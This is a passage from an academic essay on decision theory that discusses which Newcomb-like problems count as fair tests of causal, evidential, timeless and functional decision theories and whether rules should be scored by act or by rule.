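Yudkowsky's reason for preferring the wider class comes from Derek Parfit's story of a stranded hitchhiker. A traveller stranded in the desert offers a passing driver a reward, payable when they reach home. The traveller can't lie convincingly, and once home would gain nothing by paying. Yudkowsky supposes that the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol, that the reward is $100 and that the driver is completely selfish. The driver will stop only if the traveller seems likely to pay. The driver does not want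 to reward irrationality and has no opinion about decision theory. People constantly treat one another according to what they expect each other to do, so Yudkowsky sees nothing arbitrary in a problem where expectations affect payoffs.

The story answers the charge that such problems are artificial, but it doesn't show that real judges of character respond only to what people will do. Yudkowsky himself says that some people may blush more easily than others, and that some wrongly believe they will pay. A driver who goes by blushes will leave some honest travellers behind. Yudkowsky calls such situations decision-contaminated, because the future choice has some influence on the outcome but so do other features of the person. Judgments by employers and lenders presumably belong in this category, and a strict fairness condition would exclude nearly all of them.

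### Inspecting a rule to learn the choice

A predictor who reads the chooser's mind, or the source code of a computer program, has to examine the decision rule to find out what it will recommend. It may then seem that the payoff depends on the rule after all. The distinction survives if we state it as a comparison between rules. Write r(P) for the option that rule r returns in problem P. The condition is:

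if r(P) = s(P), then users of r and users of s have the same chance of each payoff in P.

The predictor may read every line of r, provided that only the final answer affects what it puts in the box. In Newcomb's problem, CDT and the rule "take everything on offer" both recommend two-boxing, so their users have the same odds of finding the million. The bonus for not using X fails the test, because users of a second rule that agrees with X about this problem but disagrees about some other one would make the same choice as users of X and collect an extra million.

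The condition also applies to the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor is right about 99 per cent of quick thinkers and only 60 per cent of slow ones, a slow one-boxer is less likely to find the million than a quick one. An overall figure for R would not show this, so a judge has to check whether the predictor is equally accurate for different ways of reaching the same choice.

But the condition compares only rules that in fact make the same choice, so someone could design a problem that meets the condition and still punishes a rule as such.

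### A simulation of one named rule

*Timeless Decision Theory* proposes a rule of the same name (TDT), a forerunner of FDT that recommends one-boxing for similar reasons. A forum post, *Problematic Problems for TDT*, describes two problems in which everyone except TDT users can do very well.

In the first, a truthful predictor offers the usual boxes and explains that it has already simulated a TDT user facing this problem. If the simulated person one-boxed, the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. Otherwise, it left the box empty. A TDT user reasons that their choice must match the simulated one, so they one-box and get $1,000,000. A CDT or EDT user works out that the simulated person one-boxed, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

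The second problem has ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000, and each person may take only one box. The predictor put the money in the box that a simulated TDT user was least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered of these if there was a tie. The best a TDT user can do is pick each box with equal probability, so the money is in box 1 and they win one time in ten. Anyone else can work this out, take box 1 and win every time. With 1,000 boxes, the TDT user's chance falls to one in 1,000.

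The problem with two boxes passes the test for equal treatment. Every one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and every two-boxer gets $1,001,000, whatever rule they use. It still seems to be aimed at TDT. To exclude it, we might add that everyone must have the same options, with the same payoff attached to each. Yudkowsky asks for something like this when he says that the mapping from choices to outcomes must be the same for all agents. But what an option would have paid depends on what we hold fixed. With a perfect predictor the figures are:

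| Problem and assumption | Chooser | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, contents held fixed | EDT user | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's problem, contents held fixed | CDT user | $0 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's problem, forecast follows the choice | Everyone | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Simulated TDT user, contents held fixed | Everyone | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
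| Simulated TDT user, simulation follows the rule | TDT user | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Simulated TDT user, simulation follows the rule | Everyone else | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

CDT holds the boxes' contents fixed when it compares options. On that basis, Newcomb's problem gives people different options and the simulation problem gives everyone the same ones. TDT lets the forecast or simulation change with the rule's output, and then Newcomb's problem gives everyone the same options and the simulation problem does not. Each rule's defenders can therefore say that the problem their rule loses is the unfair one. In a passage by Joyce that Yudkowsky quotes, a two-boxer called Rachel makes the CDT version of this argument. She wishes she had the options of Irene, a one-boxer, but she doesn't think Irene chose well.

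"The same options for everyone" is not a neutral standard for comparing CDT with TDT or FDT, because a judge must first decide what to hold fixed, and CDT differs from the other two on that.

### Attempts to rescue TDT

One reply to the simulation problem is that a TDT user could become slightly different from the simulated one. For example, a program might differ from TDT only by an irrelevant comment in its source code. If it can detect that the predictor simulated the version without the comment, it can rule out being the simulation and take both boxes without affecting the simulated choice. But the predictor could simulate this variant instead, and the variant would then lose. Programs that treat tiny differences as a reason to act independently may also stop cooperating with near-copies in a prisoner's dilemma, and such cooperation was one of TDT's main attractions.

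Another reply is that TDT users are not really facing the same problem. Everyone else knows that they are not the simulated person, while a TDT user can't rule it out, and the only reason for this difference is the rule they use. That seems right, and it suggests that the information available to people should not depend on their rule either. But a variant discussed under the post is harder to dismiss in this way. The predictor tosses a coin and simulates a CDT user if it lands heads and a TDT user if it lands tails. It doesn't reveal the result. The simulated CDT user two-boxes and the simulated TDT user one-boxes, so the real ones can expect

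- CDT: 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,001,000 = $501,000
- TDT: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000.

The predictor treats the two rules symmetrically, and CDT's users come out $1,000 ahead. But they would have done much better if CDT had recommended one-boxing, because both simulated people would then have one-boxed and the CDT user would have received $1,000,000. If TDT had recommended two-boxing, its users would have received only $1,000. CDT does better here because its users gain from TDT's one-boxing, while TDT's users lose from CDT's two-boxing. Earning more than a rival therefore does not show that a rule made the best of its situation, even in a problem that treats both rules alike.

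Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar difficulty in a footnote. They imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, their FDT user. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl, their CDT user, may win. They suggest comparing Fiona's result with Carl's result in a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Carl. Both then lose, so neither rule gains an advantage.

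The same exchange gives a clear result for the problem with two boxes:

| Rule that the predictor simulates | CDT user gets | TDT user gets |
|---|---|---|
| TDT | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| CDT | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If each rule faces a simulation of itself, TDT earns $1,000,000 and CDT earns $1,000, the same as in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. In the game with ten boxes, no rule can guarantee itself more than a one-in-ten chance against its own simulation, so the comparison gives no rule an advantage. Swapping the names works well in these examples because each problem mentions a rule in one obvious place. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know a principled way to make the swap for problems in general, or whether a matching problem always exists.

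### A predictor who can't follow everyone

The test for equal treatment assumes that the predictor can always find out what a rule will return. *Agent Simulates Predictor*, a page on the forum LessWrong, collects posts about a case in which it can't. The user cousin_it posed the problem, and another user, Chris_Leong, later asked whether it was fair.

The predictor in this case is a computer program with limited power that fills the opaque box only if it can establish that the chooser will one-box. The chooser is a much more powerful program that has the predictor's code, so it can run the code and get the forecast before choosing. Whatever the forecast is, two-boxing then pays $1,000 more. The predictor can't run the chooser's full calculation, but it doesn't need to, because a program that computes the forecast and then takes whatever pays more will two-box whichever forecast it finds.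 The predictor therefore leaves the box empty, and the powerful program gets $1,000. A simpler program that one-boxes without computing the forecast gets $1,000,000.

So far, the predictor treats programs according to their choices. But suppose a third program spends hours on a calculation the predictor can't follow, then one-boxes. The predictor can't establish that it will one-box, so the box is empty and the program gets nothing. Another program that one-boxes gets $1,000,000 because its reasoning is short enough for the predictor to follow. The problem is therefore not decision-determined. It isn't much like the alphabet case either, because the predictor has no preference for any rule and would fill the box for the third program if it could establish that the program would one-box.

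Dropping such cases would be a mistake if real situations share their structure. Suppose a person and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The program can predict the person perfectly, and the person knows it. The person writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. The program gets $1 and the person gets $9, even though the program is the better predictor. A stubborn negotiator can gain in the same way from an opponent who predicts that the negotiator won't back down.

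Repetition also makes the problem look fairer. If similar choosers face the predictor many times, the predictor can learn from the record that programs of the third kind end up one-boxing, even if it can't follow their reasoning. It would then fill the box for them, and payoffs would again depend on what choosers do.

Assuming unlimited computing power, theorists have precisely defined three roughly equivalent classes of fair problem for updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT that selects a plan for responding to every possible observation. The first consists of single-player game trees. Newcomb's problem becomes a tree in which the forecast and the real choice are two visits to the same decision point, so one plan has to cover both. The second consists of programs that can consult an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. The third uses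 provability logic, a formal language for statements about what a system of axioms can prove.

All three definitions admit Newcomb's problem. None of them covers ordinary programs with limited time and memory, so the case of the weak predictor, which depends entirely on such a limit, does not translate into any of them. These definitions therefore give "depends only on the choice" an exact meaning only when the predictor can always work out the choice.

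### When other people also make predictions

Further difficulties arise when a problem contains several agents who predict one another. A good definition should at least sort the following cases correctly:

1. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, or with one who makes random errors 1 per cent of the time, is fair.
2. Suppose that the predictor fills the box for anyone who consciously approves of one-boxing, even if it expects them to misread the instructions and take both. This is unfair, because people are paid for an opinion.
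3. Suppose that a partner in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates only with people who would cooperate in return and who would also defect against someone who always defects. This is fair, because the partner responds to how people behave.
4. Suppose that Bob cooperates only with people who have blue eyes, and that Carol cooperates only with people who would cooperate with Bob. A dilemma with Carol is unfair, because Bob's prejudice affects how she treats people.

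The third case seems harmless, but Yudkowsky and Soares's definition excludes it. The definition covers only behaviour in the problem at hand, and the partner also considers what people would do in a different dilemma. Greene's condition is too permissive. Carol's dilemma satisfies it because she never asks which decision theory anyone uses.

One could try to deal with both cases by defining fair agents as well as fair problems. A fair agent's choices would depend only on how it expects fair agents to act in fair problems. A fair problem's payoffs would depend only on acts, and all the other agents in it would be fair. Carol would then not count as fair, because her choices depend on how others treat Bob, who isn't fair himself. But the definition of a fair agent refers to fair agents, so it needs a starting point. Letting agents consider only agents simpler than themselves would provide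 one, but might exclude some sensible agents. The definition could also still allow prejudiced beliefs. If Bob sincerely expected everyone with brown eyes to defect, he could refuse to cooperate with them and still claim to be responding only to expected behaviour.

### Whether the line is worth drawing

Defining a class of fair problems can become an excuse for not solving the others. If some rule handled the weak predictor well and lost nothing elsewhere, it would be a better rule, and calling the problem unfair would only hide this. On this view, people should look for the rule that makes the best trade-offs across the problems they are likely to meet, fair or not. Yudkowsky similarly asks, in discussing the hitchhiker, what use it is to object that real life is unfair.

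One argument for drawing the line is that the classes have helped people understand the rules. Yudkowsky found the weakness he sees in CDT by asking which problems it handles perfectly, and he designed TDT to do what Gloria does on a wider class. The two positions are compatible if they answer different questions. Someone who expects to meet a predictor who fines CDT users has a practical reason to use another rule, just as the parent in the alphabet case has a reason to alphabetise. But the fine is not evidence that CDT evaluates options badly, because the predictor could have fined users of any other rule instead.

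An unfair problem can contain a fair one. Suppose CDT users receive $1 billion whatever they choose, and everyone then faces Newcomb's problem. No EDT user will be as rich as the CDT users, but an EDT user still does better to leave with $1,000,000 than with $1,000. A judge who subtracts the billion can compare the rules on the part of the payoff that depends on what people choose.

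## Scoring a rule with the prediction fixed or free to vary

A judge can score a fair version of Newcomb's problem in two ways, and the results conflict. Act-level scoring compares the options while holding the prediction fixed, so the opaque box contains the same amount whichever option the chooser takes. Rule-level scoring compares decision rules and lets the prediction change with the rule.

The scores differ widely between two imaginary trials, each with 1,000 people. In the first, the predictor has already put the million in half of the opaque boxes. An experimenter then draws lots to decide who takes one box and who takes both. Each group can expect half its opaque boxes to be full, so one-boxers average $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000. In the second trial, the experimenter draws lots before the prediction, giving half the people a rule that recommends one-boxing and the other half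 a rule that recommends two-boxing. The predictor then examines everyone and makes its predictions with R = 0.9. The one-boxing rule earns $900,000 on average, and the two-boxing rule earns $101,000.

The first trial measures how taking the second box affects a person's winnings, while the second measures the effect of using a rule that recommends taking it. One-boxers may object that the lots in the first trial override people's own decisions, so the predictor is right only half the time. Two-boxers may object to the second trial because it changes what is in the boxes, which nobody standing in front of them can do.

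The conflict doesn't arise with Neal's category-based predictor, because people who adopt a new rule stay in the same category. Two-boxing would then come out $1,000 ahead in both trials.

### "Why Ain'cha Rich?"

Defenders of EDT usually sort people by what they chose and compare their winnings. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version of the argument that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price published in 2012:

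1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see this in advance.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT recommends an option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to do what everyone knows will do better on average. But Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) that EDT maximises expected return in this sense, so assuming that rational people maximise it means assuming EDT. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. EDT users end up richer than CDT users, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT gives better advice.

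According to Schwarz in *Why ain'cha rich?*, defenders of CDT usually respond that one-boxers do tend to do better, but not because they choose better. Wells illustrates this response with a problem he calls Bluecomb, in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves the box empty for everyone else. If blue-eyed people tend to one-box, one-boxers will be rich, although each of them loses $1,000 by leaving the other box. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a neural property E, which one-boxers tend to have. In his view, EDT users get rich because people with E usually face full boxes.

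This comparison is convincing only if E, like eye colour, stays the same when a person switches from CDT to EDT. But if E is the part of the brain that stores the person's decision rule, it changes when the rule does. Wells counts E as a circumstance outside the chooser's control, which is true once the scan is over but may be false a week earlier.

Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* argues that a rational person should never envy someone else's mere choices. One may envy a person's genes if the predictor rewards genes, but anyone can make the choice that Newcomb's predictor rewards, so he advises people to "do the act you envy". Joyce's two-boxer Rachel had already answered that she envies the one-boxer's options, not her choice. Yudkowsky also asks whether a two-boxer would spend an extra hour thinking if they were sure it would lead them to a convincing argument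 for one-boxing. A consistent CDT user should say yes before the prediction and no afterwards, when being convinced would cost them $1,000.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis (1981) looked for a reverse case, in which EDT users would be the ones asked why they aren't rich, and according to Wells he concluded that there was none. A CDT user facing the boxes is certain that the predictor has richly rewarded in advance the choice that is irrational under CDT. An EDT user can never be in the equivalent position, because strong evidence that a choice comes with a large reward makes that choice rational under EDT. The lack of an exact reverse case therefore follows from the definition of EDT and is not evidence that EDT is correct.

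The causalist reply also assumes that two-boxers who found an empty box never had an opportunity to win the million. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, challenges this assumption by comparing these two-boxers with people in Frankfurt cases. In a typical Frankfurt case, a person chooses A unprompted, but someone else was ready to force them to choose A if they showed any sign of choosing B. Advocates of these cases say that the person had no alternative. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees cannot use the reply about opportunities. His argument does not apply to two-boxers who think the person did have an alternative.

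### A case about betting on baseball

Lewis ruled out only an exact mirror image, and other philosophers have since looked for problems in which EDT users end up with less money. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2008) describes a long series of baseball games in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 per cent of the time. Mary must place one of two bets before each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win.

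If she hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet wins her $2 and the Yankees bet $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox bet loses her $1 and the Yankees bet $2. An EDT user therefore always bets on the Red Sox. A CDT user who treats the result of the game as the state always bets on the Yankees, because that bet has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70.

| Announcement | EDT user, betting on the Red Sox | CDT user, betting on the Yankees |
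|---|---|---|
| "You will win" | gains $2 (10% of games) | gains $1 (90% of games) |
| "You will lose" | loses $1 (90% of games) | loses $2 (10% of games) |
| Average per game | loses $0.70 | gains $0.70 |

Ahmed and Price replied that Arntzenius had averaged over the wrong set of bets. Mary knows which announcement she has heard, and among bets placed after that announcement, those on the Red Sox do better. She could borrow the causalist reply to "Why Ain'cha Rich?" and say that CDT users are richer only because they hear good news more often. A CDT user would answer that we should hold the results of the games fixed, because they don't depend on the bets, while the announcements do.

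The story also becomes unstable if Mary knows her own habits. If she always bets on the Red Sox, she can infer from "you will lose" that the Yankees will win. She then has a reason to bet on the Yankees, which would make the announcement false. Wells calls the argument ingenious but "subtly unsound" and offers a replacement.

### The dispute over equal opportunities

In the problem Wells calls Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The chooser can buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free. Nobody would ordinarily buy it, but there is also a predictor and a light:

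- If the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects the chooser to take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box contains the bill and the predictor expects the chooser to buy it, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses another fair coin to set the light.

The chooser may look at the light at no cost, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking. With a perfect predictor, the results for people who look are:

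| Choice after looking | Light on | Light off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the box | gain $3,000 (25% of rounds) | lose $3,667 (75% of rounds) | lose $2,000 |
| Take it for free | gain $2,667 (75% of rounds) | lose $4,000 (25% of rounds) | gain $1,000 |

Buying has the higher average payoff whatever the light shows, so an EDT user who looks will buy. Knowing this, they pay the $2,000 instead of looking, take the box for free and lose $1,000 per round on average. A CDT user looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Wells gets the same recommendations with a predictor who is 99 per cent reliable.

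As with the baseball bets, EDT's choice does better in each column of the table and worse overall. But here CDT users gain no money from their better news. They see the light on more often, but a coin decides whether the box contains the cheque before the predictor does anything, so the box contains it half the time for everyone. Act-level and rule-level scoring also agree. With the contents fixed, taking the box for free is $3,000 better than buying it, and a rule that always looks and then takes the box for free earns the most over many rounds. The case is therefore harder for a defender of EDT to dismiss than Newcomb's problem is for a defender of CDT.

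A defender of EDT might blame the loss on being unable to commit in advance to taking the box for free, a commitment EDT would recommend if it were available. Wells replies that CDT users can't commit in advance either and still do better, so this inability can't explain the difference.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which Wells's main claim is true. He argues that the example could describe any of four problems, and that EDT users do at least as well as CDT users in each. As Weatherson summarises the reply, the two groups are not in equivalent situations when they decide whether to pay, because the EDT user expects to buy the box after looking and the CDT user does not. A CDT user who expected to convert to EDT before the second stage would also pay.

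Weatherson objects that the same standard would disqualify Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one. Ahmed is right that paying is sensible for anyone who expects to buy. But an agent who follows EDT expects to buy because EDT recommends it at the second stage, so a score for the whole rule should include the cost of that advice. A defender of EDT who compares whole rules by their winnings in Newcomb's problem can't switch to comparing single stages here.

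Weatherson also offers a case of his own that avoids this dispute. A fair coin lands, and the chooser sees the result and says "up" or "down". A demon, who has not seen the coin but has predicted how the chooser would respond to either result, then guesses how it landed. If the demon has learned nothing from the answer, or the answer surprises it, it guesses at random. The chooser's payoffs, in units of value, are:

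| Coin and answer | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "up". After tails, an EDT user who says "down" should expect that the demon predicted this and will guess tails, which yields 44. Saying "up" would lead the demon to guess at random, which yields 34 on average. The EDT user therefore says "down" after tails and averages 42 across heads and tails. Gallow's 2020 version of CDT recommends "up" after tails as well as heads. (Ordinary CDT does too if the chooser thinks the chance that the demon predicted "up" is above one in four.) Always saying "up" reveals nothing about the coin, so the demon always guesses at random and the average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

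The EDT user would be richer if the payoff of 400 were below 60. Yet that payoff is available only after heads, when the two rules agree, and it affects neither rule's choice after tails, when they disagree. Weatherson concludes that EDT's defenders can't coherently use "Why Ain'cha Rich?", not that EDT is wrong. His reason is that average winnings show which rule it would have been best to adopt before the coin landed, while EDT is about what to do now.

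In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow tries to keep a connection between money and rationality for causalists. Chloe, a two-boxer in his dialogue, decides that the sign of rationality is long-run wealth creation, not long-run wealth. If "creation" means what a choice adds to money already in place, this is close to act-level scoring, and a one-boxer can object to it for the same reasons.

### Greene's experiments

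Greene thinks that rules should be judged from the earlier standpoint, and he gives a method for doing so. He compares the decision theorist to a scientist who tests medicines, except that the trials are thought experiments whose results follow from the description of the case. The method has three steps:

1. Describe everything the chooser believes that bears on the decision, including the probabilities and the causal relations.
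2. Imagine a trial in which those beliefs are accurate.
3. Choose what to vary, either acts or decision theories, and compare the average payoffs.

The second step is necessary because Nozick's original story describes only what the chooser believes. A person can be very confident in a useless predictor, so to conclude that one-boxers are richer, we must also assume that the predictor is as accurate as the chooser thinks.

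When acts vary, the experimenter holds fixed whatever the act cannot affect, including the prediction, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. When decision theories vary, the trial starts when someone could adopt a theory, and theories that recommend one-boxing do far better. Greene therefore thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is mostly about what to vary, and that one-boxing is compatible with caring only about causal effects. In the smoking lesion case, his method recommends smoking whether acts or theories vary, since neither causes the lesion.

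He takes the idea of judging rules by their results from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people in separate rooms win a prize if both say "heads" or both say "tails". Standard game theory gives no reason to favour either answer, so players who follow it pick at random and win half the time. Most people say "heads" and win more often. Schelling held that if players need some rule to do better than chance, the best rule they can find is rational, whatever its justification.

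Greene argues for varying theories because it would be odd for rationality to be a handicap. If two people have the same goals, accurate beliefs, equal abilities and equal luck, he would expect the more rational one to do better. A causalist can reply that the contents of the boxes are part of a person's luck. That reply depends on whether luck includes the effects of a person's own rule on other people, so the method makes the disagreement precise without resolving it.

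### When the chooser can see the million

Gibbard and Harper described a variant in which the chooser learns what is in the opaque box before deciding whether to also take the $1,000. The act is then no longer evidence about the contents, so EDT, like CDT, recommends two-boxing whatever the box contains.

Suppose that the predictor forecasts with R = 0.9 in both versions, and that users of a third rule one-box whatever they see. The average payoffs are:

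| Rule | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $101,000 | $101,000 |
| EDT | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| One-boxing in both versions | $900,000 | $900,000 |

This is why Greene says that EDT's success does not generalise. Users of the third rule can taunt EDT users in the second version just as EDT users can taunt CDT users in the first.

Wells adds a fee for people who want to choose without looking. An EDT user who looks will two-box and can expect $101,000, while one who doesn't look will one-box and can expect $900,000. An EDT user will therefore pay up to $799,000 to avoid seeing the contents. Even after paying a smaller fee, EDT users are richer than CDT users, who look and take both boxes. But people who look and still one-box are richer than either.

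Arntzenius uses the transparent version to argue against judging rules by wealth. He calls people who leave a visible $1,000 behind "insane", and he thinks their wealth is no evidence that they are rational. He and Greene agree on every payoff, so the payoffs alone cannot settle their disagreement.

EDT users have a consistent reason for treating the two versions differently, because an act can be evidence about the box only when the prediction is unseen. Greene accepts that one could design a trial that fits this reasoning, by comparing the average returns of acts after controlling for everything the act gives no evidence about. But an EDT user who leaves the transparent version with $1,000 has to explain that the box was already empty and that nothing better was available, which is the same explanation CDT users give for their $1,000 in the opaque version.

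### Limits on the trials

Greene suspects that no theory does best in every trial that meets his conditions for a fair test. Those conditions suit ideal choosers, who have no limits on time or calculation. Someone studying real people can restore those limits, choose a set of problems and compare the weighted average payoffs of different rules.

Some problems test rules clearly but not acts. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts whether a person will go to Damascus or Aleppo and waits there. Once the person decides on one city, the other looks safer, so the calculation for single acts never settles. Nearly everyone dies under every rule, so rule-level scoring gives no preference unless a last day would be better in one city than in the other. In Ahmed's variant, the person can pay $1 for a coin whose result Death cannot predict. Half of those who buy it survive, which favours a rule that recommends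 paying. Act-level scoring supports the purchase less clearly, because travelling to Damascus after a toss seems to have the same effects as travelling there without one, apart from the lost dollar.

If someone filled the boxes a century ago, before the chooser existed, no rule the chooser adopts today can cause a different prediction. Greene says a trial that varied the prediction would test whatever process produced the chooser, not the chooser's rationality.

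The limit matters in an example that Schwarz uses against FDT. A person is sure that having children would make their life miserable. They believe their father faced the same choice and used FDT, so if FDT recommended against children, they would probably not exist. Because they prefer a miserable life to none, FDT seems to recommend having children. In Greene's kind of trial, everyone already exists when they adopt a rule, and those whose rule recommends against children are happier.

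This restriction also has a drawback. Suppose two equally accurate predictors model a person's reasoning, one a day before the person is born and the other 20 years later. FDT recommends one-boxing in both cases, because the same procedure determines the forecast and the choice. Greene's trials support one-boxing only in the second case. A defender of FDT can fairly ask why the date should matter if the forecasts are equally accurate.

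### Gauthier's dispositions and McClennen's resolutions

David Gauthier was already scoring rules this way in 1986. He proposed that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect their choices to yield at least as much utility as they would under any other disposition. He also held that acting on a disposition is rational if adopting it was rational. As Greene restates it, if following a plan maximises expected utility at one time, the person should carry it out later.

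The proposal doesn't specify when to evaluate the plan. Before the prediction, a plan to one-box has the higher expected payoff, and afterwards a plan to two-box does. In Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of resolute choice, people evaluate a plan when they resolve to follow it. Someone who sees before the prediction that one-boxing is the best plan, and resolves to follow it, should keep to that resolution when the boxes arrive. But in the usual story the chooser first hears of the prediction after it has been made, so they have made no resolution, and under McClennen's theory they should two-box. Christopher Meacham later proposed that people follow the strategy they would have chosen in advance, whether or not they actually made a resolution.

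Gauthier himself backed away from his earlier view in 1993. He now held that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the person better off than if they had never committed to it. Parfit's hitchhiker should therefore pay the driver, because being home and $100 poorer is better than being stranded in the desert. But suppose someone threatens revenge that would also harm them, and the threat fails. Carrying it out would leave them worse off than if they had never made it, so on the later view they should back down, and a good judge of character can ignore their threats. Greene counts this as a failure of the view, because someone who followed a rule of carrying out threats might rarely have to do so.

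### Whether a useful rule can recommend an irrational act

Causal theorists agree that being a one-boxer is useful, and that a person who could become one before the prediction should do so. But they deny that this makes one-boxing rational once the contents of the boxes are fixed. Schwarz draws the same distinction in objecting to FDT, arguing that people may do well because others expect them to act a certain way, even if acting that way would be a mistake.

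The philosopher William MacAskill objected to FDT in 2019 with a case about a bomb. A person must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100, and the left-hand box contains a bomb that will certainly kill whoever takes it. A predictor that is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because it predicted that the person would take the right-hand box. If it had predicted the left-hand box, it would have put no bomb there. A note from the predictor explains all this. FDT recommends the left-hand box, and MacAskill thinks this is plainly wrong, since the person can see the bomb.

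Judged as a rule, FDT's recommendation to take the left box has the better average outcome unless dying is worse than losing $10²⁶. People who always take the right box lose $100 every time, while people who always take the left almost always find both boxes empty and lose nothing, but die once in 10²⁴ cases. A defender of FDT can add that its users will almost never see a bomb, so using this example means judging the rule by its rarest failure. But someone who sees the bomb knows they are in that rare case, and good outcomes in other cases don't help them.

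This case pays people only according to their choices, unlike one that gives alphabetisers a bonus, so a defender of rule-level scoring can't dismiss it as unfair. Greene also needs the principle that the rational act is whatever the most successful decision theory recommends. The trials show which theory is the most successful, but they can't establish this principle. Gauthier needed the same principle to get from a rational disposition to a rational act.

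Act-level scoring exposes CDT to an objection similar to the one Wells makes against EDT. Wells objects that, in Newcomb Coin Toss, EDT users would choose to follow CDT if they could, even though they expect to remain rational, forget nothing and keep the same values. Before the prediction, CDT users would likewise sign a contract to one-box. For the same reason, as Yudkowsky notes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a two-boxing program that can rewrite its own code would turn itself into a one-boxer if it considered the problem early enough. Even by CDT's standards, anyone who selects a rule before the prediction has a reason to select one-boxing, but that reason disappears once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty.

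## Deciding how much a poor result should count

A critic can accept that Newcomb's problem is possible and fair, agree about the payoffs, and still call the problem contrived. The critic may mean that such a strange case can't refute a decision rule, or that a loss in a case hardly anyone meets is too small to matter.

A rule can be false in general and still be reliable in the cases where someone uses it. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. That one failure refutes the claim that the formula always gives primes, even if people rarely try 40. But someone who needs a few primes and only uses values of n below 40 loses nothing by relying on it.

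A philosopher who offers a decision rule as the standard of rational choice is making a universal claim, so one genuine counterexample refutes it. For someone who wants a rule to live by, or to build into a system, a failure matters in proportion to how often it happens and how much harm it does.

Objecting that a case is rare is also different from objecting that it is impossible. In a passage that thiagovscoelho quotes, Mackie claims that the situation is "not merely of a kind that we are most unlikely to encounter" but one that cannot occur. If it is only unlikely, a standard of rational choice still has to cover it. A theorist could restrict the standard to ordinary choices, along the lines of Nozick's temperature regulator, but would then have to say where ordinary choices end and what makes other choices rational.

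The comparison with primes is limited because nobody can check that two-boxing is irrational the way anyone can check that 1,681 is not prime. The usual evidence is that two-boxing seems irrational, so a counterexample based on it is only as reliable as that impression.

### Intuitions about strange cases

Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, uses a short play to show how much the details of a story can affect such impressions. Professor Causey, a CDT user, works in a building where the electrical sockets scan the brain of anyone who approaches and predict whether that person will touch them. The results are:

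| | Socket predicted a touch | Socket predicted no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Touch the socket | A shock | A pleasant tune |
| Leave it alone | A slightly worse shock | Nothing |

Touching a socket is better whatever it predicted, so Causey touches every one he passes. His behaviour looks absurd, because the sockets predict very accurately and he gets a shock every time, while visitors who walk past come to no harm.

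Following EDT can also lead to behavior that looks absurd. Suppose Professor Evidentia, who uses EDT, is about to fire a stun gun at a visitor called Neutra, for Neutra's own good. A week earlier, a device predicted whether she would fire, and gave Neutra 20 shocks, each as painful as the stun gun's, only if it predicted that she wouldn't. Evidentia doesn't know whether Neutra was shocked, but firing would be excellent evidence that Neutra escaped the 20 shocks. When Neutra tries to tell her what happened, she puts her fingers in her ears, because once she knew, EDT would recommend putting the gun down.

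But the two choices have the same structure. Touching the socket and putting down the gun both correspond to two-boxing, while leaving the socket alone and firing the gun both correspond to one-boxing. Neutra calls both professors irrational, and almost no decision theorist holds a view that would support both judgments. Elga concludes that the "window-dressing" misleads our intuitions in at least one of the cases. Perhaps readers don't quite believe the story, and suspect that the sockets are ordinary and the device is a smoke detector. If the professors shared these suspicions strongly enough, their own rules would require them to stop.

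The two cases require very different degrees of suspicion. Suppose the tune and the difference between the two shocks are each worth a tenth of an ordinary shock. CDT then recommends leaving a socket alone if the chance that it is ordinary is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. For Evidentia, firing means one shock in total. If s is the chance that the device is a smoke detector, and the device is otherwise never wrong, refraining means an expected 20(1 − s) shocks, so EDT recommends refraining only if s is above 95 per cent.

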